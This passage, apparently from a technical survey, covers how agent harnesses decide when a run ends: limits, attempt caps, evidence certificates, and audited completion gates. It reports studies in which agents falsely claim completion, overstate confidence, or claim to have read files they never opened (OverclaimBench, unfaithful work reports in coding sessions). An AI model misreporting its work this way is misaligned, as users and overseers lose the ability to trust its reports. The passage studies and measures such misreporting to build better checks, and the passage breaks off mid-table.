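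The version that rated every draft stopped after 2.4 rounds on average, but the ratings still more than doubled the cost. Stopping when the Critic approved a draft saved nothing, because the Critic never approved one early.

The best-rated round scored 0.115 higher than the sixth, which suggests that the last draft is often not the best one. Part of this gap is probably luck, since the highest of six noisy ratings tends to be an overestimate. For the CSV importer, the harness can use measured loading times to keep the fastest version that passes the tests.

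### The importer loop with limits

The following pseudocode combines the importer's success criterion with limits and a no-progress detector. `check` is the three-result check on the tests, the loading time and the test files, and has its own ten-minute limit.

```
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 5
MAX_STALE    = 3     # attempts in a row without improvement

function speed_up_importer(start):
    budget = shared_budget(steps=200, dollars=10, minutes=90)

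    first = check(start)
    if first is PASS:            return NO_OP
    if first is COULD_NOT_RUN:   return BLOCKED(first.reason)

    best = first
    feedback = first.report
    stale = 0

    repeat MAX_ATTEMPTS times:
        turn    = run_agent(feedback, budget)
        version = copy_source_files()
        result  = check(version)

        # 1. Success criterion
        if result is PASS:       return SUCCESS(version)

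        # 2. Faults that another attempt cannot fix
        if result is COULD_NOT_RUN and check(start) is COULD_NOT_RUN:
            return BLOCKED(result.reason)
        if turn.error:           return ERROR(turn.error)

        # 3. Shared limits
        if budget.used_up:       return EXHAUSTED(budget.which)

        # 4. Lack of progress
        if better(result, best):
            best = result
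            stale = 0
        else:
            stale = stale + 1
        if stale == MAX_STALE:   return STALLED(best)

        feedback = result.report

    return EXHAUSTED("attempts")
```

Inside `run_agent`, the harness tests the budget before every model call, including calls by sub-agents, and kills any running tool at the 90-minute limit. The final check may finish after that. In the worst case, the harness also reruns the check on the starting version, so the run can take about 110 minutes.

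The harness tests the success criterion before the limits because the agent may finish the work on its last permitted step. If the harness tested the limits first, it would record a correct result as exhausted. Reaching a limit doesn't count as success, because the harness returns `SUCCESS` only when `check` passes.

The function `better` compares a new version with the best one so far. It returns true if fewer import tests fail, or if the same tests pass and the slowest load is at least 10 percent faster. Without that margin, ordinary timing variation could look like progress. A version that could not be checked never counts as better.

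Every exit has a name, so a program that calls this function can tell what to do next.

| Terminal state | What happened | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The check passed on a saved version | Use that version |
| No-op | The importer already met the criterion | Nothing, or choose a larger test file |
| Blocked | The check doesn't run even on the original code | Repair the check |
| Stalled | Three attempts in a row brought no improvement | Change the approach or the task |
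| Exhausted | The run reached a limit | Decide whether a higher limit is worth the cost |
| Error | The harness met an error it could not recover from | Fix the cause and start again |

The first five names come from Macedo, who insists that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. By Macedo's count, 74 percent of the fifty loops in the Loop Library have named terminal states.

The products report in different ways that a run has reached a limit. Strands returns a stop reason such as `limit_turns`. Anthropic's SDK returns an error label, and after a single request it also raises an error that the calling program has to handle. Vercel's SDK logs a warning when its default limit cuts off a run, but not when the developer set the limit, so the developer's code has to record why the run ended. Codex has a separate budget-limited state for goals. OpenAI specifies that an agent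 in that state should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and identify the next useful step.

The harness also needs rules for which errors end the run. Claude Code's goal command drops the goal after errors that usually need the user to fix them, such as an empty credit balance or an unavailable model. It keeps the goal active after temporary errors, such as an overloaded server.

### How many attempts to allow

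A cap on attempts should depend on how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and each failure lowers that chance. Suppose that 80 percent of tasks are solvable, that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability 0.4, and that the check never makes a mistake. After *n* failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the task is solvable:

*P* = (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.2)

The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.4 × *P*.

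| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Share of all tasks solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 28% | 32% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 51% |
| 3 | 46% | 19% | 63% |
| 4 | 34% | 14% | 70% |
| 5 | 24% | 9.5% | 74% |
| 6 | 16% | 6.3% | 76% |

Out of 100 tasks, 80 are solvable. After five attempts at each task, about six of the 80 are still unsolved, along with the 20 unsolvable ones. So a task that is still unsolved after five attempts has about a 6 in 26 chance of being solvable.

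Whether a sixth attempt is worth making depends on its cost. If an attempt costs $2 and a finished task is worth $20, another attempt is worth making only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of success. The fifth attempt is the last to meet that standard, so the cap should be five. At the same prices, the cap should be three if each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability 0.7, and seven if the probability is 0.2.

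A developer can estimate both numbers from earlier runs. If 32 out of 100 tasks succeeded on the first attempt and another 19 on the second, the failure rate per attempt at solvable tasks is 19/32, or about 0.59. The success rate is then about 0.41, and the solvable share is 0.32/0.41, or about 78 percent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that sees its earlier work may repeat the same mistake, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed than the table shows, while a useful error message can make them more likely to succeed. This is also why the importer loop may stop after three attempts, even though the fourth has a 19 percent chance of success in the table. That figure is based only on the fact that the earlier attempts failed, while the harness also has evidence that none of them improved the importer.

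### Limits that a model judges

In Claude Code, a user can add a limit to the wording of a goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns". No code enforces this limit. According to Anthropic, the working model reports its progress against the clause in each turn, and the evaluating model judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. Shrivastava's proof doesn't cover this arrangement, because the stop depends on what two models write.

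The count can be wrong or missing, because the working model may miscount or fail to report it, and a summary of older messages may leave it out. Claude Code keeps its own count of evaluated turns and shows it to the user, but according to Anthropic's description, the evaluating model receives only the condition and the conversation. The displayed count also resets to zero when the user resumes a session.

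Even a correct count doesn't control the cost, because a turn in this sense can contain hundreds of model calls. Claude Code could also record a goal as achieved when tests are still failing. If the goal is "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns", it is literally true after 20 turns whether or not the tests pass, so the evaluating model could report it as met.

In Codex, the model may mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can move it to the budget-limited state. In Claude Code, a user can set a firm time limit by running the goal non-interactively from the command line. Pressing Ctrl+C stops such a run, and on Linux `timeout -s INT 90m claude -p "/goal …"` sends the same signal after 90 minutes. A clause in the goal asking the agent to finish earlier and report what remains is still useful.

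## Accepting a claim of completion only with recorded evidence

A limit can end a run without showing that the work is done. When the agent writes that it has finished, the harness can require the record of the run to support this claim before accepting it. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. The agent submits a certificate, a structured record that links each part of its answer to tool results from the run. A program without a language model then checks the certificate and decides whether the run may end as complete.

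The method suits tasks that end in an answer, such as a figure from a database, where there is no test suite to run. For the CSV importer, checking the exit code and measuring the loading time is simpler.

### The contract, the ledger and the certificate

Suppose a user asks how many parcels the Leeds depot shipped in total on 3 and 4 March. The agent has a tool that returns one depot's figure for one day.

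The task contract defines what a complete answer needs. Someone has to write it before the run, and the agent can't change it. Here it requires one answer, `total`, which must be the sum of exactly two Leeds records, one for each date, with a numerical tolerance of zero.

The evidence ledger holds a receipt for every tool call. A receipt identifies the task, the tool and the call, and it stores digests of the request and the response. It also records where in the response the value stands, whether the call succeeded, and what the data covers. A program called the adapter builds these receipts from the log. In this run, the agent made three calls:

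| Receipt | Depot | Date | Parcels | Call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Leeds | 3 March | 120 | Yes |
| r2 | Leeds | 4 March | 95 | Yes |
| r3 | Leeds | 5 March | 88 | Yes |

The agent writes the certificate. In a correct one, it claims that `total` is 215, cites r1 and r2, and names the calculation as a sum. In a faulty one, it claims that `total` is 208 and cites r1 and r3.

The verifier runs its checks in this order:

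1. The certificate carries the digest of the right task description.
2. It names the right task, and its digest of the ledger matches the current ledger.
3. Every required answer is present, with no forbidden extras and no conflicting identifiers.
4. Every cited receipt exists, and its call succeeded and passed validation.
5. The number of receipts is right, and they cover the right entity and dates.
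6. The contract allows the named calculation.
7. The verifier repeats the calculation and gets the claimed value, within the tolerance.

The certificate for 215 passes all seven checks. The certificate for 208 fails at check 5, because r3 covers 5 March. Check 7 alone would have missed the mistake, since 120 + 88 is 208. The verifier returns "continue" with a code for the reason, and the agent can then cite r2 instead.

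Check 7 works only for a fixed list of calculations, which includes sums, differences, ratios and sorting. The verifier never runs code that the agent wrote, so it can't check a conclusion that needs other kinds of reasoning.

The verifier returns either "complete" or "continue". It also returns "continue" when it has an internal error, so a broken verifier can keep the agent working after it has reached a correct answer, until a limit ends the run. A separate rule decides whether the agent is stuck, because an agent that fails a check may still be able to recover.

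### The static study

Liu first tested the gate on snapshots of runs, each frozen at a point where the agent might stop. The tasks were synthetic and came in six forms, including lookups, sums, comparisons over time and questions whose data is missing. Liu admitted a task only if two separate programs agreed on the right answer. The main results cover 36 tasks held out from development. Each task has one clean snapshot and eight faulty ones, each with a different fault, for a total of 36 clean and 288 faulty snapshots.

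| What decides | Faulty snapshots accepted, out of 288 | Clean snapshots refused, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate gate | 0 | 0 |
| Model critic that reads the full trace | 56 | 18 |
| Reference check that knows the right answer | 144 | 0 |
| Critic core | 252 | 0 |
| Self-check | 252 | 0 |
| Fixed heuristic | 252 | 0 |
| Completion signal | 252 | 0 |

The self-check row is not evidence that agents are bad at judging their own work, because Liu doesn't describe what this arm, called "self-verification", did. The paper groups it with the completion signal and the heuristic as common weak signals, and it scored exactly the same as both. The only model calls Liu reports for the static study are the 324 made by the full-trace critic, so the self-check may have read a stored approval without any model judging the work.

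The critic core, which Liu took from existing software and used as the main comparator, has a similar problem. Fixed rules in its code decided every static snapshot without calling a model, so the headline difference of 252 to 0 compares one set of rules with another.

The full-trace critic is therefore the only comparator known to have used a model's judgement here. It accepted 19 percent of the faulty snapshots and refused half of the clean ones. A failed network connection explains at most one of these refusals. The critic ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already an older model in August 2026, so a current model might do considerably better.

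The reference check had the right answers and still accepted 144 faulty snapshots, presumably because half of all the faulty snapshots had the right answer and only the evidence was defective. For example, an agent might report the correct total but cite a record that doesn't exist. Liu counts accepting this as unsafe, which makes sense if someone has to be able to trace the answer. But it isn't a false acceptance, because the answer is right. The 252 and the 56 may therefore both include many correct answers.

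### The closed-loop study

In a second study, Liu let the runs continue to see whether agents finish their work under the gate, which frozen snapshots can't show. Liu ran each of 24 new tasks from two starting points, one where the agent already had the evidence for a full answer and one where the work was incomplete but recoverable. The agent could then make up to four decisions and three more tool calls in each run.

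Liu ran every start three times under each of four stopping rules, for 576 runs. The main results exclude two tasks that challenged the assumptions about what the gate can trust. The comparison controller in the table is the critic core plus its surrounding software, which allows one recovery attempt when the agent seems stuck.

| What decides | Premature stops, out of 66 | Supported completions, out of 132 | Complete work refused, out of 66 | Decisions per run |
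|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate gate | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Comparison controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Critic core alone | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Full-trace critic | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |

The zero in the first row nearly follows from the design, because the gate lets a run end as complete only when the evidence satisfies the contract, and the study counts a stop as premature when that evidence is missing. The supported completions are more informative. The gate had 97 and the controller 92, a difference of 3.8 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 9.1. Liu had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 10 points, so the gate passed that test, but the evidence that it helps agents finish more tasks is weak.

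Neither the gate nor the controller refused any complete work. If all 66 runs that began with full evidence ended as supported completions, then 31 of the 66 that began with incomplete evidence did so under the gate, and 26 under the controller. The controller stopped the other 40 too early, while the other 35 under the gate ended without a completed answer. So the gate mostly turned false claims of success into unfinished runs, which a user can at least recognise and restart.

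The agent under the gate recovered successfully in 18 of the incomplete runs, and 17 of those runs then ended in a supported completion. The other 14 supported completions may have needed only a corrected certificate.

Compared with the controller, the gate added an average of 0.90 decisions, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds and $0.00246 per run. Over 132 runs that comes to about 32 cents, or less than one cent for each of the 40 premature stops it avoided. A larger model or longer task histories would cost more. Liu set the share of incomplete starts at half. If agents rarely stop early, most of the extra money is spent on runs with no premature stop to prevent.

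### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Liu chose the faults to match the checks, and acknowledges that this favours the gate. Liu also switched off checks one at a time to see which faults would get through.

| Fault in the snapshot | Check switched off | Faulty snapshots then accepted, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| A required answer is missing | Required answers | 36 |
| The value changed after retrieval | Repeated calculation | 36 |
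| The evidence covers the wrong entity or date | Task and scope | 12 |
| A successful call contains an error | Success and validation | 0 |
| A cited receipt doesn't exist | Ledger and references | 0 |

Only one check catches each of the first two faults, while other checks caught the last two anyway. The static study is therefore closer to a test that the program works as written than to an estimate of how often it would fail in use. A fault that no check covers would presumably get through every time. The closed-loop study included three types of fault that were not in the first study, and the gate had no premature stops in 18 runs, against 6 for the controller. But Liu still defined these faults in terms of the contract, so they provide little evidence about problems outside it.

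The contract and the ledger also have to be right. If the user wanted the Leeds total without returned parcels and the contract doesn't mention returns, 215 still passes every check. A faulty adapter could label a record for 5 March as 4 March, and the verifier would accept the label. The digests show whether a ledger has changed, but not who created the ledger or whether the database was correct. *ADF-EA* (2026) also requires that no action still in progress could invalidate the result, which Liu's seven checks don't cover. A total read while the depot is still uploading its figures would fail this requirement.

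The study is also limited because it has a single author, uses one planner and model setup, and includes only 22 tasks in its main closed-loop comparison. The model generated separate proposals for each stopping rule, so some of the difference in their results may come from the proposals. Liu reports no independent reproduction. The released files contain the outcome of every run but not the agents' original proposals, so other researchers can recalculate the totals but can't rescore the certificates.

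The design is easier to defend than the reported results. If the contract and the ledger are correct, an accepted answer has a traceable source for every required part, however confident or careless the model was. The study doesn't show how often people can write such contracts for real work.

### Gates that check the work itself

Liu's verifier looks only at records of the run, whereas *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) requires checks that run on the agent's work. A model divides the user's goal into a series of stages, each with an executable check. The harness marks the goal as done only after every check on the path has run and passed. Deng proves that this rules out false success under three assumptions: a check never passes when its condition is false, the harness can't mark the goal as done any other way, and the conditions together cover the whole goal.

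The third assumption is the weak one, because a model writes the checks. In an early test, the goal specified a file called `hello.py`, but the model's checks referred to `hellopy.py`. The agent passed the checks and reported success, though the result was wrong. Deng then added an audit of the plan that runs before any work starts. A 61-line script looks for missing file names, tests and rejection rules, and a model looks for gaps in meaning.

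Deng compared the system with two others, Reflexion and StateFlow, on 70 coding tasks with three models.

| System | "Done" and correct | "Done" but wrong | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 1,050 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 1,050 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 1,050 |

Deng's table lists 85 correct results for Goal-Autopilot, but with that figure the outcomes add up to 1,055 runs. The paper's separate results for each group of tasks give 80.

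When Goal-Autopilot reported a task done, it was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Reflexion and 53 percent for StateFlow. But StateFlow finished more than three times as many tasks. The audit blocked 866 of Goal-Autopilot's 928 stalled runs before the agent did anything. On real bugs from open-source projects, Goal-Autopilot solved none in 750 runs and accepted five results, all of them wrong. Deng attributes the gap with StateFlow to the executed checks, since StateFlow has similar stages without them, but the audit clearly accounts for much of it. In a smaller pilot, the audit also blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct work.

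*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets models decide whether a task is complete but restricts what each one can see and do. An executor carries out one part of the task. An auditor then inspects the files, processes or screen with read-only tools, without seeing the executor's full history. If the harness detects that the auditor changed anything relevant, the audit report no longer counts as evidence. A manager with no access to the computer uses the audit reports to decide whether to continue, and may return "done" only when the audited state satisfies the original task.

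In one task, an agent had to apply heading styles through the menus of LibreOffice, an office program. The ordinary Claude Code loop edited the file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored 0. The new harness scored 0.89; its executor used the menus, and its auditor read the file to confirm the style of all 15 headings.

With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the harness raised the pass rate from 51.8 to 80.7 percent on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, while using 2.3 times as many tokens. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised success from 69.7 to 77.2 percent with 24 percent fewer tokens. The harness changes the planning, the executor's memory and the auditing together, so these comparisons don't show how much the auditor contributed. The auditor is also a model and can misread what it inspects, whereas Liu's verifier always returns the same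 verdict for the same records.

Huang, Hsia and colleagues (*Proof-or-Stop*, 2026) come closer to isolating the effect of a binding gate, a review that work must pass before it can move on. They planted faults in coding runs and counted cases that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A simple loop had 31 such cases in 1,800, a loop with a reviewer had 14, and a loop with a binding gate had 2. The experiment used only 24 tasks and one family of models, and even the simple loop failed this way less than 2 percent of the time.

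A harness can also make an agent keep working without asking for any evidence, by rejecting its first "done" or telling it to check again. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested eight versions of this with seven models. On Terminal-Bench, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.7 percentage points to a gain of 17.9, depending on the model and the version. Versions that rejected the claim raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points on average but cost 60 to 76 percent more than the ordinary loop. Using a separate critic raised accuracy more than those versions did and cost less.

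All of these gates check the agent's work after it has acted, so they can't undo a mistake such as a payment to the wrong account. Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, therefore argue for certifying a planned sequence of actions before any of it runs. Checking each action alone isn't enough, they note, because if a policy allows five queries to a protected database, six queries can each look permissible and still break the rule together. Their argument is conceptual. It also covers only whether actions are permitted, so an agent could follow every rule and still leave the task unfinished.

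## How accurate agents are when they say they have finished

A gate that blocks false claims of completion is worth adding only if agents often make such claims. Research on how often they do so measures three different abilities, which the CSV importer can illustrate.

| Ability | What the agent might write | What a program can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the state | "The file still takes 41 seconds to load" | The importer at that moment |
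| Predicting success | "This change has an 80 percent chance of passing" | The result of the final check |
| Describing the work | "I timed three runs" | The log of the run |

An agent can be good at reporting what it did and poor at judging whether the task is finished. It may describe every step truthfully but still say it has finished when it has overlooked a requirement.

### Reporting the stage of a task

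Wang and colleagues, who surveyed how frameworks end the loop, also measured how accurately models report a task's progress. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They added an instruction to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: `NEEDS_INFO` while the agent is gathering information, `READY` when it is about to act, `POST_OBS` when something has changed but work remains, and `COMPLETED` when nothing remains.

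A program worked out the correct tag without using the model's answer:

1. It replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. It read the environment's state to see whether anything had changed and whether the task's success conditions held.
3. It fixed the correct tag, and only then looked at the one the model had written.

The state can't show whether an agent that hasn't acted yet is still gathering information, so the program accepted either of the first two tags at that stage. Twenty of the 114 telecom tasks also require the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and these count as complete only after the transfer.

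| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, which the original parser rejected, so it scored zero at every stage under the strict rules. The table shows its results after the researchers removed the wrapper. A harness that expects a bare tag could not have read the original replies. Four of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks had a similar problem because they left out the tag at least 90 percent of the time.

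Despite GPT-5.5's poor mid-task score, most of its mid-task errors would probably not make a harness stop too early. In the five models that were weakest mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage before any action, and the other 10 to 18 percent claimed completion too early. A harness that only looks for `COMPLETED` would correctly continue after either of the early-stage tags. Based on these figures, GPT-5.5 claimed completion too early in roughly 8 to 16 percent of its mid-task messages. Its mistakes also cluster within runs. In two thirds of the GPT-5.5 runs with at least two mid-task messages, every mid-task tag was wrong, so waiting for two matching tags would not help much.

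GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake. It never reported unfinished work as complete mid-task, but it missed 70 of 135 completions. Eighteen of these came after the agent had handed the customer to a human, and another 42 came before the customer had written anything like "fixed" or "thanks". The agent may have been waiting for the customer to confirm the repair, which seems sensible because it can't read the environment's hidden state. But the researchers used a keyword search to detect confirmation, and they don't claim that caution caused the pattern. A loop that waited for this model's tag before stopping would tend to run too long.

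τ²-bench also has a mode without a customer, in which the model ends the run by calling `done`. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks in this mode, and GPT-5.5 on 30. Some of these runs are premature completions, like the one that stopped at 27.5 megabits per second, but a zero doesn't prove that the model believed the work was finished.

In a separate set of scripted tasks, the researchers removed the tool that the agent needed for its last step and stated that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. A model may have meant only that it had nothing left to do, but a harness that read the tag would have stopped with the user's task unfinished.

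Asking again didn't correct false reports of completion. After six models had wrongly reported that they were finished, researchers asked for the state in a follow-up, and all 820 answers were `COMPLETED` again. Deleting the earlier tag from the conversation raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6 percent. When a model had only forgotten the tag, asking directly produced the right state 98 percent of the time, though in all of those cases the right answer was that the agent still needed information.

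### Changing what ends the run

Wang and colleagues then tested how the stopping rule affects the work. Eight models each attempted 12 scripted two-step tasks, six times per task under each of four arrangements. After each attempt, a program checked the environment to determine whether both steps were complete.

| What controls the loop | Task completed | Ended by a missing tag | Ended by a false "completed" | Stalled |
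|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's progress tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| A reply without a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The harness reads the state and tells the model to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The same, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A run stalled when the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add. The third arrangement did no better than the first because, although the harness detected that work remained, the model kept asking for details that nobody would supply. The message in the fourth arrangement included an instruction to use defaults for anything missing. The user's messages in the first two arrangements also allowed this, so the fair comparison is between the fourth arrangement's 81.1 percent and the 40.8 percent and 53.8 percent of the first and second.

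False claims of completion ended very few of these runs. Missing tags ended more, because under the first rule the harness stopped the session whenever a text reply had no tag. Two of the eight models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs lost this way, and one model completed more tasks with the tag rule than without it. The arrangements also differed in more than the stopping rule, since only the first included instructions about tags, and in the last two the harness wrote the message that kept the agent working. The results therefore support combining a check of the true state with instructions on how to proceed, but they don't show how much each contributed.

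### Reaching the goal without stopping

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) studies agents that act in simulated houses. An agent might switch on a lamp as instructed but keep walking through the house because it hasn't noticed that it succeeded. Most benchmarks for such agents score this the same as never finding the lamp.

The agents saw one camera image per step and got no message about whether an action had worked. To finish, an agent had to submit a report with a status such as "success", "on" or "closed". A program then compared the report with the hidden state of the house. Each run received two scores, one for whether the house ended in the required state and one for whether the agent also reported this correctly.

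| Model | Required state reached | Reached and correctly reported | Share of reached states lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 30.7% | 26.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 52% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 56% |

Doubao and InternVL changed the house correctly about equally often, but Doubao scored more than twice as high when a correct report was also required. Even when the task was only to click on a visible object, InternVL reached the goal in 79.2 percent of runs but ended only 16.0 percent of them successfully. InternVL and the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL mostly ran out of steps without reporting anything, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often reported a state that wasn't true.

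A model with poor judgement can still have a small gap between the two scores. One that reports success in every run would have no gap on tasks where success is the right report, but it would make a false claim in every failed run. Chen and colleagues therefore counted false reports separately. They also told the agents whether their actions had worked. This helped most models reach the goal more often, but it improved reports only in models that already tended to base them on what they had achieved.

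### Calibration and discrimination

Predictions of success can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. They are well calibrated if the stated chances match what happens, so that about 80 percent of tasks given an 80 percent estimate succeed. They discriminate well if successful tasks get higher estimates than failed ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

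Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 35 of them.

| | Estimate for each success | Estimate for each failure | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 90% | 92% | 1.0 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which results to accept. Agent B overestimates its success by 57 percentage points, yet a harness that accepts only results with an estimate above 92 percent would make no mistakes. A developer with records of earlier tasks can correct Agent B's estimates, but no correction would make Agent A's estimates useful for telling successes from failures. Discrimination is therefore more important than calibration for a stopping rule.

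### Predicting success before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both properties on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the attempt, it saw the steps so far at the 25, 50 and 75 percent marks. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). In one variant of this review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

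The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

After the work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 77 percent on average, but it succeeded 22 percent of the time. Its estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones (AUROC 0.51), which is a bigger problem for a stopping rule than the overconfidence.

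All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after an ordinary review, even though they had less information. With only 100 tasks, and 22 successes for Gemini, none of these differences is statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent had to add a dark mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name that the underlying browser engine expects. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

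Confidence usually fell as agents worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58 percent at the first checkpoint to 37 and then 17 percent, but when the same model saw the finished patches, the average was 61 percent. The fall was about as large in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, so a harness that stopped a run whenever the agent became doubtful would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

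Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates and brought them closer to the true success rates. In one patch that failed, an agent had added a field to a list of data that the website Open Library fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer that had to look for bugs found that another function would still drop the field from the output, and gave the patch 25 percent.

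Not all of the improvement reflects better judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 points on wrong ones, so the new instruction only made the model more pessimistic. Adjusting the original estimates with a standard statistical correction gave better calibration than looking for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on wrong patches and 5 on correct ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two models found real faults, but the samples are too small to confirm it. Searching for bugs cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

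Based on these figures, a harness that accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70 percent would accept 72 percent of the three models' wrong patches after an ordinary review and 45 percent after a search for bugs. The models were also overconfident about patches by other models, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact numbers may no longer apply.

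### Claims about work that never happened

The log of a run usually shows whether the agent did what it describes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting, in the final response, work that the agent's own records show it didn't do. The definition depends only on the accuracy of the report, so a false "I read every file" is an overclaim even if the resulting review is excellent.

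The benchmark OverclaimBench has five tasks that require the agent to review a set of files: planning a software team's next period of work, checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security faults, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. The agent was also instructed to report how it had chosen what to review.

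The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final response with the list of unread files. Eleven models contributed 100 runs each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks, contributed 40 runs.

| Result | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete reviews |
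|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read from every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| It missed files and admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It missed files and didn't mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The last two rows are the misleading responses. They make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews and 54.6 percent of all runs. The rate among incomplete reviews ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The type of misleading response also varied by model. Grok 4.6 claimed a complete review in 9.8 percent of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 65.9 percent. A harness that searched only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading responses.

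The researchers had planted faults in the files, such as a security hole or an error in a proof. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58.2 percent of these faults, while agents that had read from every file missed 32.4 percent. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

One possible remedy is to have the agent split the reading among sub-agents. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or forbade this. Requiring sub-agents led to more complete reviews, but the models were no more honest when a review was still incomplete. The GPT models misled in nearly all incomplete reviews under both conditions, and the Claude models misled more often when they used sub-agents. A main agent that receives summaries from several sub-agents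 may know less about what they skipped, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

These rates apply to the five tasks, not to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with nested folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. However, they counted opening a file as reading it, which may make the rates too low. Only 19.3 percent of runs read every line, so agents that opened every file may also have given a false impression of how thoroughly they had read them.

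### False reports in real coding sessions

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because researchers often find false reports by looking for complaints. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. According to Smyth and colleagues, 22.58 percent of the misaligned episodes identified, not of all sessions, involved the agent reporting inaccurately on its own work. The method relies on developers correcting the agent or objecting in the conversation, so it misses false reports that nobody noticed.

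Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started with 1,221 of those reporting problems and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims.

| Type of claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
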